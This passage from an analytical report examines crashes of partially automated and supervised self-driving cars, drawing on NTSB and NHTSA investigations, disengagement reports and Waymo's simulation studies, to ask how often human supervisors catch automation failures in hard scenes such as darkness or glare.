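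The sky isn't needed to explain the software's failure either. According to NHTSA, the car braked for an emergency only if its camera and radar agreed, and both were designed to detect the vehicle ahead in a rear-end collision. The camera's software had learned from pictures of the backs of vehicles, so it did not recognise the side of a trailer as a target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA then tested a similar Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path. A dozen manufacturers told the agency much the same about their own emergency braking.

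Nobody knows where the driver was looking. The NTSB inferred that he was inattentive from his lack of any response and from how he had used the car. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. His last input came almost two minutes before impact, when he raised the cruising speed. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, but they could not rule it out because his phone and one laptop were damaged.

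A driver who saw the truck and trusted the car to brake could have left the same record, as some drivers did in the Swedish track experiments. But those drivers had the obstacle in full view for only 2.5 seconds. A driver is less likely to have watched a truck cross the road for several seconds without trying to brake, even at the end.

The same kind of collision happened in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Trouble With Semi Trucks & Another Shakeup Of The Autopilot Team* (2019) quotes the NTSB's preliminary finding that neither the driver nor the car took evasive action. The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for nearly the last eight seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* estimates from the car's video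 that the truck was moving at 11 mph. At that speed, the truck had been in the car's lane for nearly three seconds if the car hit it about 45 feet from its front, as at Williston. The driver could have seen the truck approaching before that, but how much earlier depends on the view to the side.

### A stopped car on a lit motorway

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. The crash is one of two covered in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

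Ford had programmed the car's cruise control not to brake for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, and the car was doing almost 75. Ford told investigators that false alarms from signs and bridges become more likely at that speed and range. The separate emergency braking system can respond to a stopped car, but only when the camera and radar data together indicate with high confidence that it is a hazard. Ford said it wouldn't expect any current system of that type to reach the necessary confidence given the speed, the stationary target, the movements of nearby vehicles and the darkness.

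Darkness was only part of the problem, since the cruise control would not have responded to the Honda in daylight either. Investigators couldn't tell how much the dark affected the emergency braking, because the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected had stored no data on the crash.

The scene was much easier for a driver than an unlit road. The highway was straight, the weather was clear and lamps stood on the median about every 270 feet. A woman driving a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford reached the Honda first and avoided it with a quick lane change, though she said she did not jerk the wheel. She estimated that the collision followed 5 to 15 seconds later, so the Ford's driver probably had a clear view of the Honda for at least five seconds. He needed 3.2 seconds to stop, so even the shortest estimate left him nearly two seconds to recognise a stopped car.

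The evidence about the Honda's lights is mixed. The woman couldn't recall seeing any, and the Ford's driver told the company he didn't remember tail lights. But police found the tail lights on and a hazard light flashing after the crash, and a stretched filament in one bulb showed that a brake light or parking light was on at impact. Even with its lights on, a stopped car can look like a moving one from a distance at night until the driver has watched the gap close. The woman's narrow escape suggests that the scene was not easy even for an attentive driver.

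In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked through the windscreen for at most 0.4 seconds, in three glances. He spent most of the rest looking at the central screen, which showed directions to a charging station. He had been alerted to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert came only after he had looked away for at least five seconds, so he watched the road for at most about 3.4 of the last 13 seconds.

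Ford's driver-monitoring software nevertheless rated him attentive during the last five seconds. It alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A 0.2-second glance is too short to judge whether the car ahead is moving, and a car at 75 mph travels 22 feet in that time.

The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." His last glance lasted 0.2 seconds and ended at impact, when the Honda would have filled much of his view, so his description doesn't show that the car was impossible to see a few seconds earlier. Two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

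### Two stopped cars in Philadelphia

The second BlueCruise crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had parked a Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the drivers of the Prius and the Elantra died.

The software had the same limits as in San Antonio, but the driver's failure had several causes. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired her, that cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and that she was probably using her phone. The monitoring camera couldn't tell whether she was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. According to Spotlight PA (2026), prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date.

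A sober, attentive driver might also have found this scene hard, at least at that speed. Shortly before the crash, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis avoided the stopped cars by swerving, but lost control and hit the barriers. Investigators know she saw the cars, but not how far away she was or how fast she was going.

Speed made the scene much harder. The formula highway designers use gives a stopping distance of about 770 feet from 72 mph and 360 feet from 45 mph. An alert driver on this dark stretch who recognised the cars at 300 feet, took 0.75 seconds to reach the brake and braked at 0.7 g would have stopped with about 150 feet to spare from 45 mph, but would have hit the Elantra at about 25 mph from 72 mph. The NTSB also concluded that, at the speed limit, the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or reduce the impact.

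The Ford's speed-assistance feature read speed limits and could have kept the car at a lower speed without driver action, but drivers could use BlueCruise without the feature or set it to allow 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB named this among the contributing causes.

### How long drivers had the hazard in view

NHTSA studied a much larger group of crashes when it investigated Autopilot between 2021 and 2024. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. NHTSA examined 143 of these in detail, and for 109 it could measure how long before impact the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver. The calculation in the last column of the table assumes that the driver takes 0.75 seconds to reach the brake and then brakes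 at 0.7 g, with no time allowed for recognizing the hazard.

| Hazard in view before impact | Crashes | Share | Could a driver stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | Yes |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | Yes |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | Depends on speed: needs 2.2 seconds at 45 mph and 3.0 at 70 mph |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Only at low speed |

In 54% of these crashes, the driver had the hazard in view for five seconds or more. In 7%, even a fully attentive driver might only have been able to soften the impact. The 2-to-5-second group is the hardest to judge because the time a driver needs depends on speed. With a hazard in view for three seconds, a driver at 70 mph has to reach for the brake immediately, while a driver at 25 mph has time to spare.

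The timings measure when a hazard came into view, which may be well before a person would have recognised it. In Tempe, the NTSB found a clear line of sight for 5.6 seconds, which would put the crash in the 5-to-10-second row. But the police estimated that it would have taken until 2.2 seconds before impact for 85% of drivers to recognise Herzberg. If many of the Autopilot crashes involved similarly dim hazards, the table understates how hard those scenes were. NHTSA does not break the crashes down by lighting.

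The agency could also measure the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or began less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that drivers were not engaged enough, even though they had passed Tesla's attention checks. But some may have been looking at the hazard and waiting for the car to respond, which would also cause late braking.

Two of NHTSA's examples involve hazards that were large or came with an obvious warning. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway, and the agency judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it. In North Carolina in March 2023, another Tesla struck a child getting off a school bus. A child stepping out from beside a bus could be hidden at first, but the bus is a warning to slow down. NHTSA relied on public information about this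 crash rather than its own reconstruction, so its judgement that the child and the bus were both visible is less certain.

By contrast, NHTSA's earlier review of airbag crashes involving Autopilot, conducted after Williston, reported that most had given the system and driver less than three seconds to react. That review included crashes in which another vehicle hit the Tesla or cut in front of it. In all 109 timed crashes in the later review, the Tesla drove into something, and the agency had already set aside 165 crashes that it attributed to the other vehicle. Short-notice hazards therefore probably make up more than 7% of all the failures that supervisors face.

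Short notice and inattention can also combine in the same crash. The 2017 review cites a General Motors study in which most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. After such a glance, a driver can still stop for a hazard that is in view for ten seconds, but if the hazard is in view for only three, the glance may take up all the available time. It is then hard to say whether the scene or the glance caused the crash.

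### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

A separate NHTSA inquiry into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility offers the most likely examples of scenes that were hard for both the software and the driver. In the nine crashes described earlier, the software either missed the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact.

In 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a deeper review than its preliminary evaluation. When the Autopilot inquiry reached that stage, the agency said it would extend its crash analysis and examine whether the system was undermining the driver's supervision. That inquiry led to a December 2023 recall of every Tesla with Autopilot.

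The published summary of the nine crashes doesn't establish how long an attentive driver could have seen each hazard, or where the drivers were looking. A driver facing a low sun can lower the visor or shift position, but a fixed camera can't, so the hazard in a glare crash may have been hard to see only for the software. Fog and dust hide a hazard from both the driver and the camera. In a reconstruction, investigators could determine how long each hazard was visible by measuring how far people can see in similar conditions, but they rarely find the same fog when they return to the site.

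NHTSA is concerned that the software kept driving as if visibility were good. Unlike Tesla in 2016, the agency did not use poor visibility to excuse anyone. Anyone in the driver's seat can tell that fog hides the road ahead, and a driver controlling the pedals would normally slow down, but a supervisor may assume that a car holding its speed can detect hazards further ahead than they can.

### Who gains from calling a scene hard

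A manufacturer has a reason to say that anyone would have missed a hazard, because this makes the car's failure look like an ordinary human one. But Tesla can't claim that the trailer at Williston was invisible and also hold the driver responsible for missing it. If nobody could have seen the trailer, the driver was no safeguard, and telling owners that they must always be ready to take over would not have helped. If an attentive driver could have seen it, the sky explains at most why the car missed it.

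Ford made a narrower claim about San Antonio, that the scene was beyond the sensors of the day. This defends the product against a charge of being defective but leaves the driver responsible. The claim fits how these systems work, but it makes the human backup essential, and Ford had not clearly told drivers so. According to Spotlight PA, NTSB board member Michael Graham worries that manufacturers disclose the difficulty with stationary vehicles only in manuals that many people don't read in full. The NTSB found that Ford's manual didn't say that, above 65 mph, the cruise control would not brake for stationary vehicles. The technical limit may also be temporary, because a recent federal standard for emergency braking covers scenarios like these two crashes.

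Drivers have a similar motive, since nobody was careless if nobody could have seen the hazard. This doesn't mean the San Antonio driver was lying. People who look up at the last moment do see something appear suddenly, and they may not know how long they had been looking away. People with no stake in the outcome can also be honestly mistaken. Tempe's police chief called that crash hard for anyone to avoid because she had watched a video that made the road look much darker than it was.

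Investigators can have reasons to emphasise how visible a hazard was. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot inquiry in 2017, it found no defect in the car and cited the long time that the Williston truck had been visible as evidence of an extended distraction. By 2024 it was treating drivers' failure to notice plainly visible hazards as evidence that the car did not keep them engaged, and it linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Both conclusions depend on the hazards having been easy to see, so NHTSA had little reason in either case to ask how many were hard to recognise.

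The best protection against all of these motives is to measure visibility independently of what anyone said about it, using physical facts such as the position of the sun, the slope of the road and the spacing of street lamps. Evidence from other drivers who met the same hazard also helps, although one who avoided it shows only that avoiding it was possible. In all three cases where someone suggested that the driver could not have seen the hazard in time, at Williston, Tempe and San Antonio, measurements indicated that the driver had more time to see it than the claim implied. Three cases are too few to conclude that such claims are usually wrong, particularly when investigators are more likely to examine the ones that look doubtful.

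### Sorting the cases

The automation failed in all of these crashes. The table sorts them by how hard the scene would have been for a driver watching the road.

| Crash | Hazard in view | Where the driver was looking | Who first called it hard | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | 7 to 10 seconds | Unknown, but probably not at the truck | Tesla, for car and driver | Hard for the software, easy for an attentive driver |
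| Delray Beach, 2019 | At least about 3 seconds | Unknown | Nobody identified | Undetermined |
| North Carolina, 2023 | Long enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, according to NHTSA | Unknown | Nobody identified | Probably easy for an attentive driver |
| Warrenton, 2023 | Long enough to avoid the crash, according to NHTSA | Unknown | Nobody identified | Hard for the software, easy for an attentive driver |
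| San Antonio, 2024 | Probably 5 seconds or more | Mostly at the central screen | Ford, for the software | Hard for the software, manageable for an attentive driver |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Not established | Probably at a phone | Ford, for the software | Undetermined |
| Nine FSD crashes in poor visibility | Not established | Not established | NHTSA, for the software | Undetermined, but some were probably hard for both |

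None of the individual crashes was clearly hard for both the software and the supervisor. Tempe comes closest, because the crossing was hard for the software and perhaps for a minority of alert drivers. Among the 109 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed, the 8 with less than two seconds' notice were hard for almost any supervisor, and some of the 42 with two to five seconds' notice must have been too. The investigated crashes therefore suggest that supervisors failed more often because they were inattentive or trusted the car than because the scene was hard.

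That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a driver who isn't watching gives no evidence about how hard the scene was. The San Antonio driver would have hit the Honda whether it was brightly lit or almost invisible. His failure isn't evidence that an attentive driver would have succeeded, and the only evidence for that is the timing, the lighting and the woman who changed lanes. When most supervisors in a set of crashes were looking elsewhere, the crash reports would look much the same whether the scenes were easy or hard.

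The selection of crashes also favours those caused by inattention. NHTSA opened its Autopilot inquiry because Teslas kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, which usually have flashing lights. A crash that no driver could have avoided raises fewer questions about driver monitoring, so it is less likely to become a case study. All of these supervisors were ordinary drivers, and test operators may look away less often. Better-trained supervisors would avoid some of the crashes caused by inattention but not those caused by the scene, so the scene would account for a larger share of the remaining crashes.

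The scenes may also have contributed to the inattention. The Williston, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes all happened on simple roads with little traffic. The Tesla in Williston had detected no vehicle ahead for more than a minute and a half, the San Antonio witness described sparse traffic, and police in Philadelphia reported no congestion. Roads like these give a supervisor little reason to look up, and the software of the time was bad at handling the hazards that appeared, a crossing truck or a stopped car. If that pattern is common, supervisors will tend to be least attentive before some of the failures where they are most needed. But people mostly use Autopilot and BlueCruise on open highways, so crashes would cluster there even if drivers were equally inattentive everywhere.

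## What test-fleet and crash statistics show about human interventions

Investigators choose which crashes to study, so the cases in the previous section may not be typical. A complete list of crashes would solve that problem, but it would leave out the times a supervisor prevented one, so it couldn't show how often supervisors succeed.

### One crash file from two different fleets

Suppose that two invented fleets each meet a million hazards, 900,000 by day and 100,000 in the dark.

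| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failures by day | 50 | 50 |
| Automation failures in the dark | 250 | 5,000 |
| Share the supervisor misses by day | 2% | 2% |
| Share the supervisor misses in the dark | 40% | 2% |
| Crashes by day | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes in the dark | 100 | 100 |
| Failures the supervisor catches | 199 | 4,949 |
| Catch rate | 66% | 98% |

Each fleet reports 101 crashes, 100 of them in the dark. Fleet A has strong shared difficulty. Its supervisors miss 5.8% of hazards overall, so if their misses were independent of the automation's 300 failures, about 17 failures would get through instead of 101. In Fleet B, darkness makes no difference to the supervisors, and the covariance is zero. Fleet A should worry about what its supervisors can see at night, while Fleet B needs better software. The crash reports can't distinguish the two fleets because they include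 only cases where the supervisor failed, and either fleet's reports, taken alone, would suggest that supervisors never help.

Crash reports also include many crashes that neither the automation nor the supervisor caused. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with Level 3 to 5 automation. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents the agency's review of 1,493 of these crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automation had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before each crash. In 94% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the other vehicle struck the automated one.

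Judging by Espeland's yearly percentages, about 400 of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes happened with a safety driver aboard, and in roughly 90 of those the driver had deliberately switched off the automation before the impact. These drivers noticed a problem and acted, but still crashed. One took over and reversed away from a car that was backing towards the vehicle, but the other car kept coming and they collided. Without a count of the drivers who acted and avoided a crash, nobody can say whether 90 is a lot.

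Espeland sorts the crashes by type but not by lighting, and gives no mileage. In 38 crashes with a safety driver aboard, the vehicle drove forwards into something other than moving traffic, and in six of those it hit a pedestrian or an animal. As driverless fleets grew, the share of crashes with a safety driver aboard fell from about 95% in 2021 to about 11% in the first half of 2025, so each year's data provide less evidence about supervisors than the previous year's.

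Some crash data also omit the worst failures. US Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that Tesla relies on the car to transmit the data for its FSD safety statistics, so a crash that destroys the transmitter may never be counted. Several fatal crashes have reportedly been missed this way.

### Disengagement reports

A disengagement is a switch from automation to human control. Companies testing in California have had to report disengagements to the state, so the reports include interventions that ended well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes two types. In an automatic disengagement, the software detects a fault or has low confidence in what to do, and hands over control. In a manual disengagement, the supervisor takes control, which may be to prevent a collision or only out of distrust or discomfort.

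Yearly disengagement rates vary too much to measure how good the software is. According to the supplement to *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), companies testing in California reported 33.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018, 0.75 in 2019, 0.21 in 2020 and 2.0 in 2021. (The supplement prints 0.2 for 2021, but its counts give 2.0.) The software is unlikely to have become 45 times better between 2018 and 2019 and then more than nine times worse between 2020 and 2021. Changes in which companies were testing, and in what they counted, probably explain most of the variation.

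Even a steady fall in the intervention rate would not show whether the software had improved. *Safety Case Templates* warns that the rate may drop because drivers come to trust a car that has not improved, and complacent drivers catch a smaller share of the car's errors.

The reports also cover announced failures better than silent ones. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a study by Boggs and colleagues in which people initiated only 25% of disengagements. It also quotes the state's definition of disengagement reaction time, which is measured from when the test driver receives an alert. A silent failure triggers no alert, so this definition gives no reaction time for a supervisor who catches one.

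Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, examined the causes of disengagements in Waymo cars that had test drivers aboard and entered service in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022. Disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies fell sharply after about six months. Those it attributed to perception, meaning that a camera, lidar or radar had not detected objects accurately, leveled off at about one per car every four years. Per mile, perception disengagements became more frequent in cars that had covered more than 18,000 miles.

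This fits the earlier suggestion that developers may fix easier faults first and leave the failures that supervisors also find hard, but the support is weak. Jäger and colleagues didn't know which software version each car was running, and a person may easily see an object that a lidar has misread. These analyses sort disengagements by cause or by who initiated them, not by lighting, occlusion or type of road user.

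### What would have happened without the intervention

To tell which disengagements were true catches, researchers have to work out what the car would have done if the supervisor had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports this analysis for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel.

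For each disengagement, a simulation started at the moment the operator took over. The simulated car ran the same software version on the recorded sensor data and kept driving without the operator. If its path overlapped the recorded path of another road user, a model of how someone would brake or swerve in response replaced that road user's recorded movements. If the two still touched, it was counted as a contact.

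In simulation, 27 of Waymo's disengagements led to contact, and more than 99.9% did not. That implies at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles, so counting each one as a prevented collision would overstate the number prevented at least a thousandfold. Waymo counted every switch to manual control here, which is broader than California's definition of a disengagement, so the overcount may be smaller for the state's reports.

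Calculating a catch rate also requires counting the failures that the operators did not catch. The cars had 19 real contacts with an operator aboard. Counting all of them as misses gives a catch rate of 27 out of 46, or 59%. But in 13 of the 19, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and other people also caused most of the rest. In two of the 19, the operator had already taken over, and the impact was worse in a simulation without the takeover. If only those two count as misses, the catch rate is 27 out of 29, or 93%. The estimate depends mostly on what counts as a failure of the automation. Many of the 27 catches also began with another driver's mistake, and in some of them the simulated software braked hard but still couldn't avoid contact.

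Five of the simulated collisions would have been severe enough to set off an airbag. In one, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In two others, a vehicle pulled out from behind something that blocked the view. The operators avoided all five, so supervisors can sometimes catch failures in hard scenes. Schwall and colleagues describe the circumstances in detail only for the most severe events and don't break the data down by lighting. No car struck a pedestrian or cyclist, in reality or in simulation, so the data can't show how well operators catch a failure to detect a pedestrian in the dark.

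Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, because the other driver might have reacted differently, and that some harmless disengagements might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. They also warn that the operators' results don't predict how ordinary drivers would do. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. Waymo was also judging its own operators and software with its own models.

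Waymo's better-known later studies cover cars with nobody at the wheel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one by Kusano and colleagues, which found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries over 7.1 million driverless miles than human benchmarks would predict. A second study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. These studies help estimate how often the automation fails, but not how often human supervisors catch its failures, because the cars had no supervisors.

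### Crashes at dusk

Crash rates by lighting could reveal shared difficulty without any record of catches, if they covered both people and automation. Suppose dusk triples crashes per mile for both. The difficulty is shared, but the ratio of the automation's rate to the human rate is the same at dusk as by day, so someone looking only at that ratio might conclude that dusk made no difference. If dusk tripled only the automation's rate, the ratio would triple too. This divergent difficulty would be better for supervision, because people would cope with the scenes that defeat the software. A study that only compares automation with people can therefore find divergent difficulty but tends to miss shared difficulty.

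The best-known result of this kind comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding. They matched each of 548 crashes of automated test vehicles in California with five crashes of ordinary cars at the same place or a similar one nearby, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated vehicles (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79), and the odds that it happened during a turn were about twice as high. They suggest that cameras may adapt too slowly to changing light and that shadows and reflections may cause sensor errors, but they didn't test either explanation.

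The dusk result rests on about 14 crashes, the 2.55% of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes that the supplement places at dawn or dusk. The share among human-driven crashes was higher, at 4.89%. The odds were therefore about half as high for the automated vehicles before matching and statistical adjustment, and five times as high afterward. Adjustment can legitimately reverse a comparison, but a change that large based on about 14 crashes calls for caution.

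An odds ratio also doesn't measure crashes per mile. Suppose that over the same distance, people have five crashes at dusk and 100 at other times, while automated cars have five at dusk and 19 at other times. The odds ratio is 5.3 even though both have the same number of crashes at dusk, because the automated cars have far fewer crashes at other times.

The figures also don't isolate the automation's performance. Most of these vehicles had a person aboard, so a collision could mean that the software failed, that the person failed to correct it, or that neither could have prevented it. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's wider set of crash records, a person was driving in 72% of the cases where a test vehicle rear-ended another car.

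The odds that a crash happened in rain were only a third as high for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. Abdel-Aty and Ding attribute this partly to radar, but test fleets can also stay off the road in bad weather. Waymo's Phoenix service, for example, didn't run driverless cars in heavy rain, and matching crashes by place and time doesn't correct for that.

*Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds* (Hope, 2024) reported that automated vehicles struggle in "low-light conditions". This claim is broader than the study supports. Crashes in the dark made up a smaller share for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and only about two of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes happened on unlit roads at night, where drivers have the most trouble seeing pedestrians.

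*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) provides newer data on 1,477 crashes of automated vehicles. The table compares the lighting in the three sets of crashes.

| Lighting | 548 automated, California | 35,133 human-driven, California | 1,477 automated, newer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 75.6% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Dark, or not recorded | 21.9% | 28.4% | 35.2% |

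Crashes at dawn and dusk make up no larger a share of the newer set than of the older one. The larger share of crashes in the dark could mean that automation does worse at night, or equally that the fleets now do more of their driving at night. Nobody can tell which without the number of miles driven in each kind of light.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* tries to correct some of the weaknesses in the 2024 study. It includes only driverless operation, which removes the supervisor from the comparison, and it allows for differences in which crashes the police would have recorded. These differences can be large. Schwall and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police, whereas operators of automated vehicles report even slight bumps. But the paper still compares the mix of crashes that occurred, not the risk of crashing. If driverless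 cars had a higher share of their crashes at dusk, that would suggest a weakness in the automation, but it wouldn't show whether people's risk also rises at dusk.

### Robotaxis with a monitor on board

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors on board, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares the 14 crashes with an estimated 800,000 miles, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles.

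For comparison, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a rate of 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars. The rate for Tesla's cars with a monitor aboard was therefore about three times as high.

The comparison is rough because both mileages are estimates, the two fleets drive on different roads, and 14 crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 10 and 29 per million miles. A higher rate also does not show that the monitors were poor. Like Fleet B's supervisors, they may have caught nearly all of a large number of failures. NHTSA's file includes crashes but not the cases where a monitor stopped the car in time to prevent one.

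For months the public couldn't learn what had happened in the crashes either. According to Electrek, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to redact every account it filed with NHTSA, until it released all 17 it had filed by then. Electrek judged that the automation was not at fault in most of the crashes. EVwire (2026), which published the accounts, puts the average speed at 5.9 mph. In one crash, the car was waiting at a flashing yellow arrow with a monitor aboard when the vehicle behind drove into it.

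A few crashes are more relevant to supervision. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists a collision with a cyclist and another with an animal at 27 mph, both in September 2025, when every car still had a monitor. Whether these scenes were hard for both the car and the monitor depends on how long the monitor could see the cyclist or animal before impact.

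According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), the file has since grown to 43 reports, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph. Crashes at walking pace in car parks are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch a missed pedestrian at 45 mph. Tesla has reported zero injuries over 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. That total excludes miles with a monitor aboard, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of crashes that monitors failed to prevent.

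Tesla reports some of its supervised testing separately, as Level 2 driver assistance. AutoGuide describes four crashes from those reports in September 2026, all involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, with test drivers at the wheel. In one, a Cybercab hit another car on a Philadelphia highway at 53 mph at about 10 p.m. Crashes of supervised cars at high speed and at night bear most directly on whether the same scenes are hard for both the automation and its supervisor, but Tesla has withheld the accounts of all four crashes as confidential business information.

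An intervention can also cause a crash. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026) describes collisions that happened after remote operators took over. In Austin in July 2025, the safety operator on board couldn't get the car to move, and a remote operator then drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators intervene, so the crash rate per intervention is unknown.

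### The records that would settle the question

To measure the catch rate by scene, researchers would need a list of the moments when the automation would have caused a collision, whether or not the supervisor prevented it. For each one, they would need to know the lighting, anything that blocked the view, the type of road user and how long the hazard was visible. To rule out inattention and lack of time, they would also need to know where the supervisor was looking and when the supervisor acted.

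Only developers are likely to have all of this. Waymo already had most of it in 2020, because it stored sensor data, simulated what would have followed each disengagement, kept the scenarios in a library and monitored its operators. Regulators have only parts of it, with NHTSA holding records of crashes and California holding records of disengagements.

Researchers would need about 32 failures in each condition to distinguish a catch rate of 90% by day from one of 60% in the dark. Waymo's operators prevented about one simulated collision every 226,000 miles in 2019. At that rate, if a fifth of the failures happened in the dark, collecting 32 of those would take about 36 million miles. That much driving is possible, since Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. But better software fails less often, so a newer fleet would need more miles, and companies want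 to remove the supervisor well before a fleet has driven that far.

Removing supervisors offers another way to measure catches. If a company ran the same software version on the same streets at the same hours, with supervisors in only some of the cars, the difference in crash rates would show what the supervisors had prevented. If the supervised cars had a tenth as many automation-caused crashes per mile, the catch rate would be 90%. The company could calculate this separately for day and night. Espeland's tables already separate crashes with and without a safety driver, but they don't include miles or software versions. Companies also tend to remove supervisors from the software they trust most, so a comparison that didn't match versions would be biased.

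*RAVE Checklist*, by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues at Waymo, IIHS, Chalmers University and elsewhere, recommends good practice for studies of automated vehicles' crash records. According to the summary in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), such studies should match crashes with exposure and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. An outside researcher could apply the same rules to the failures that operators catch if developers released those records with the miles driven in each kind of scene. A developer whose operators caught far fewer failures at night would have little commercial reason to publish that result, though it would have good reason to correct the problem.
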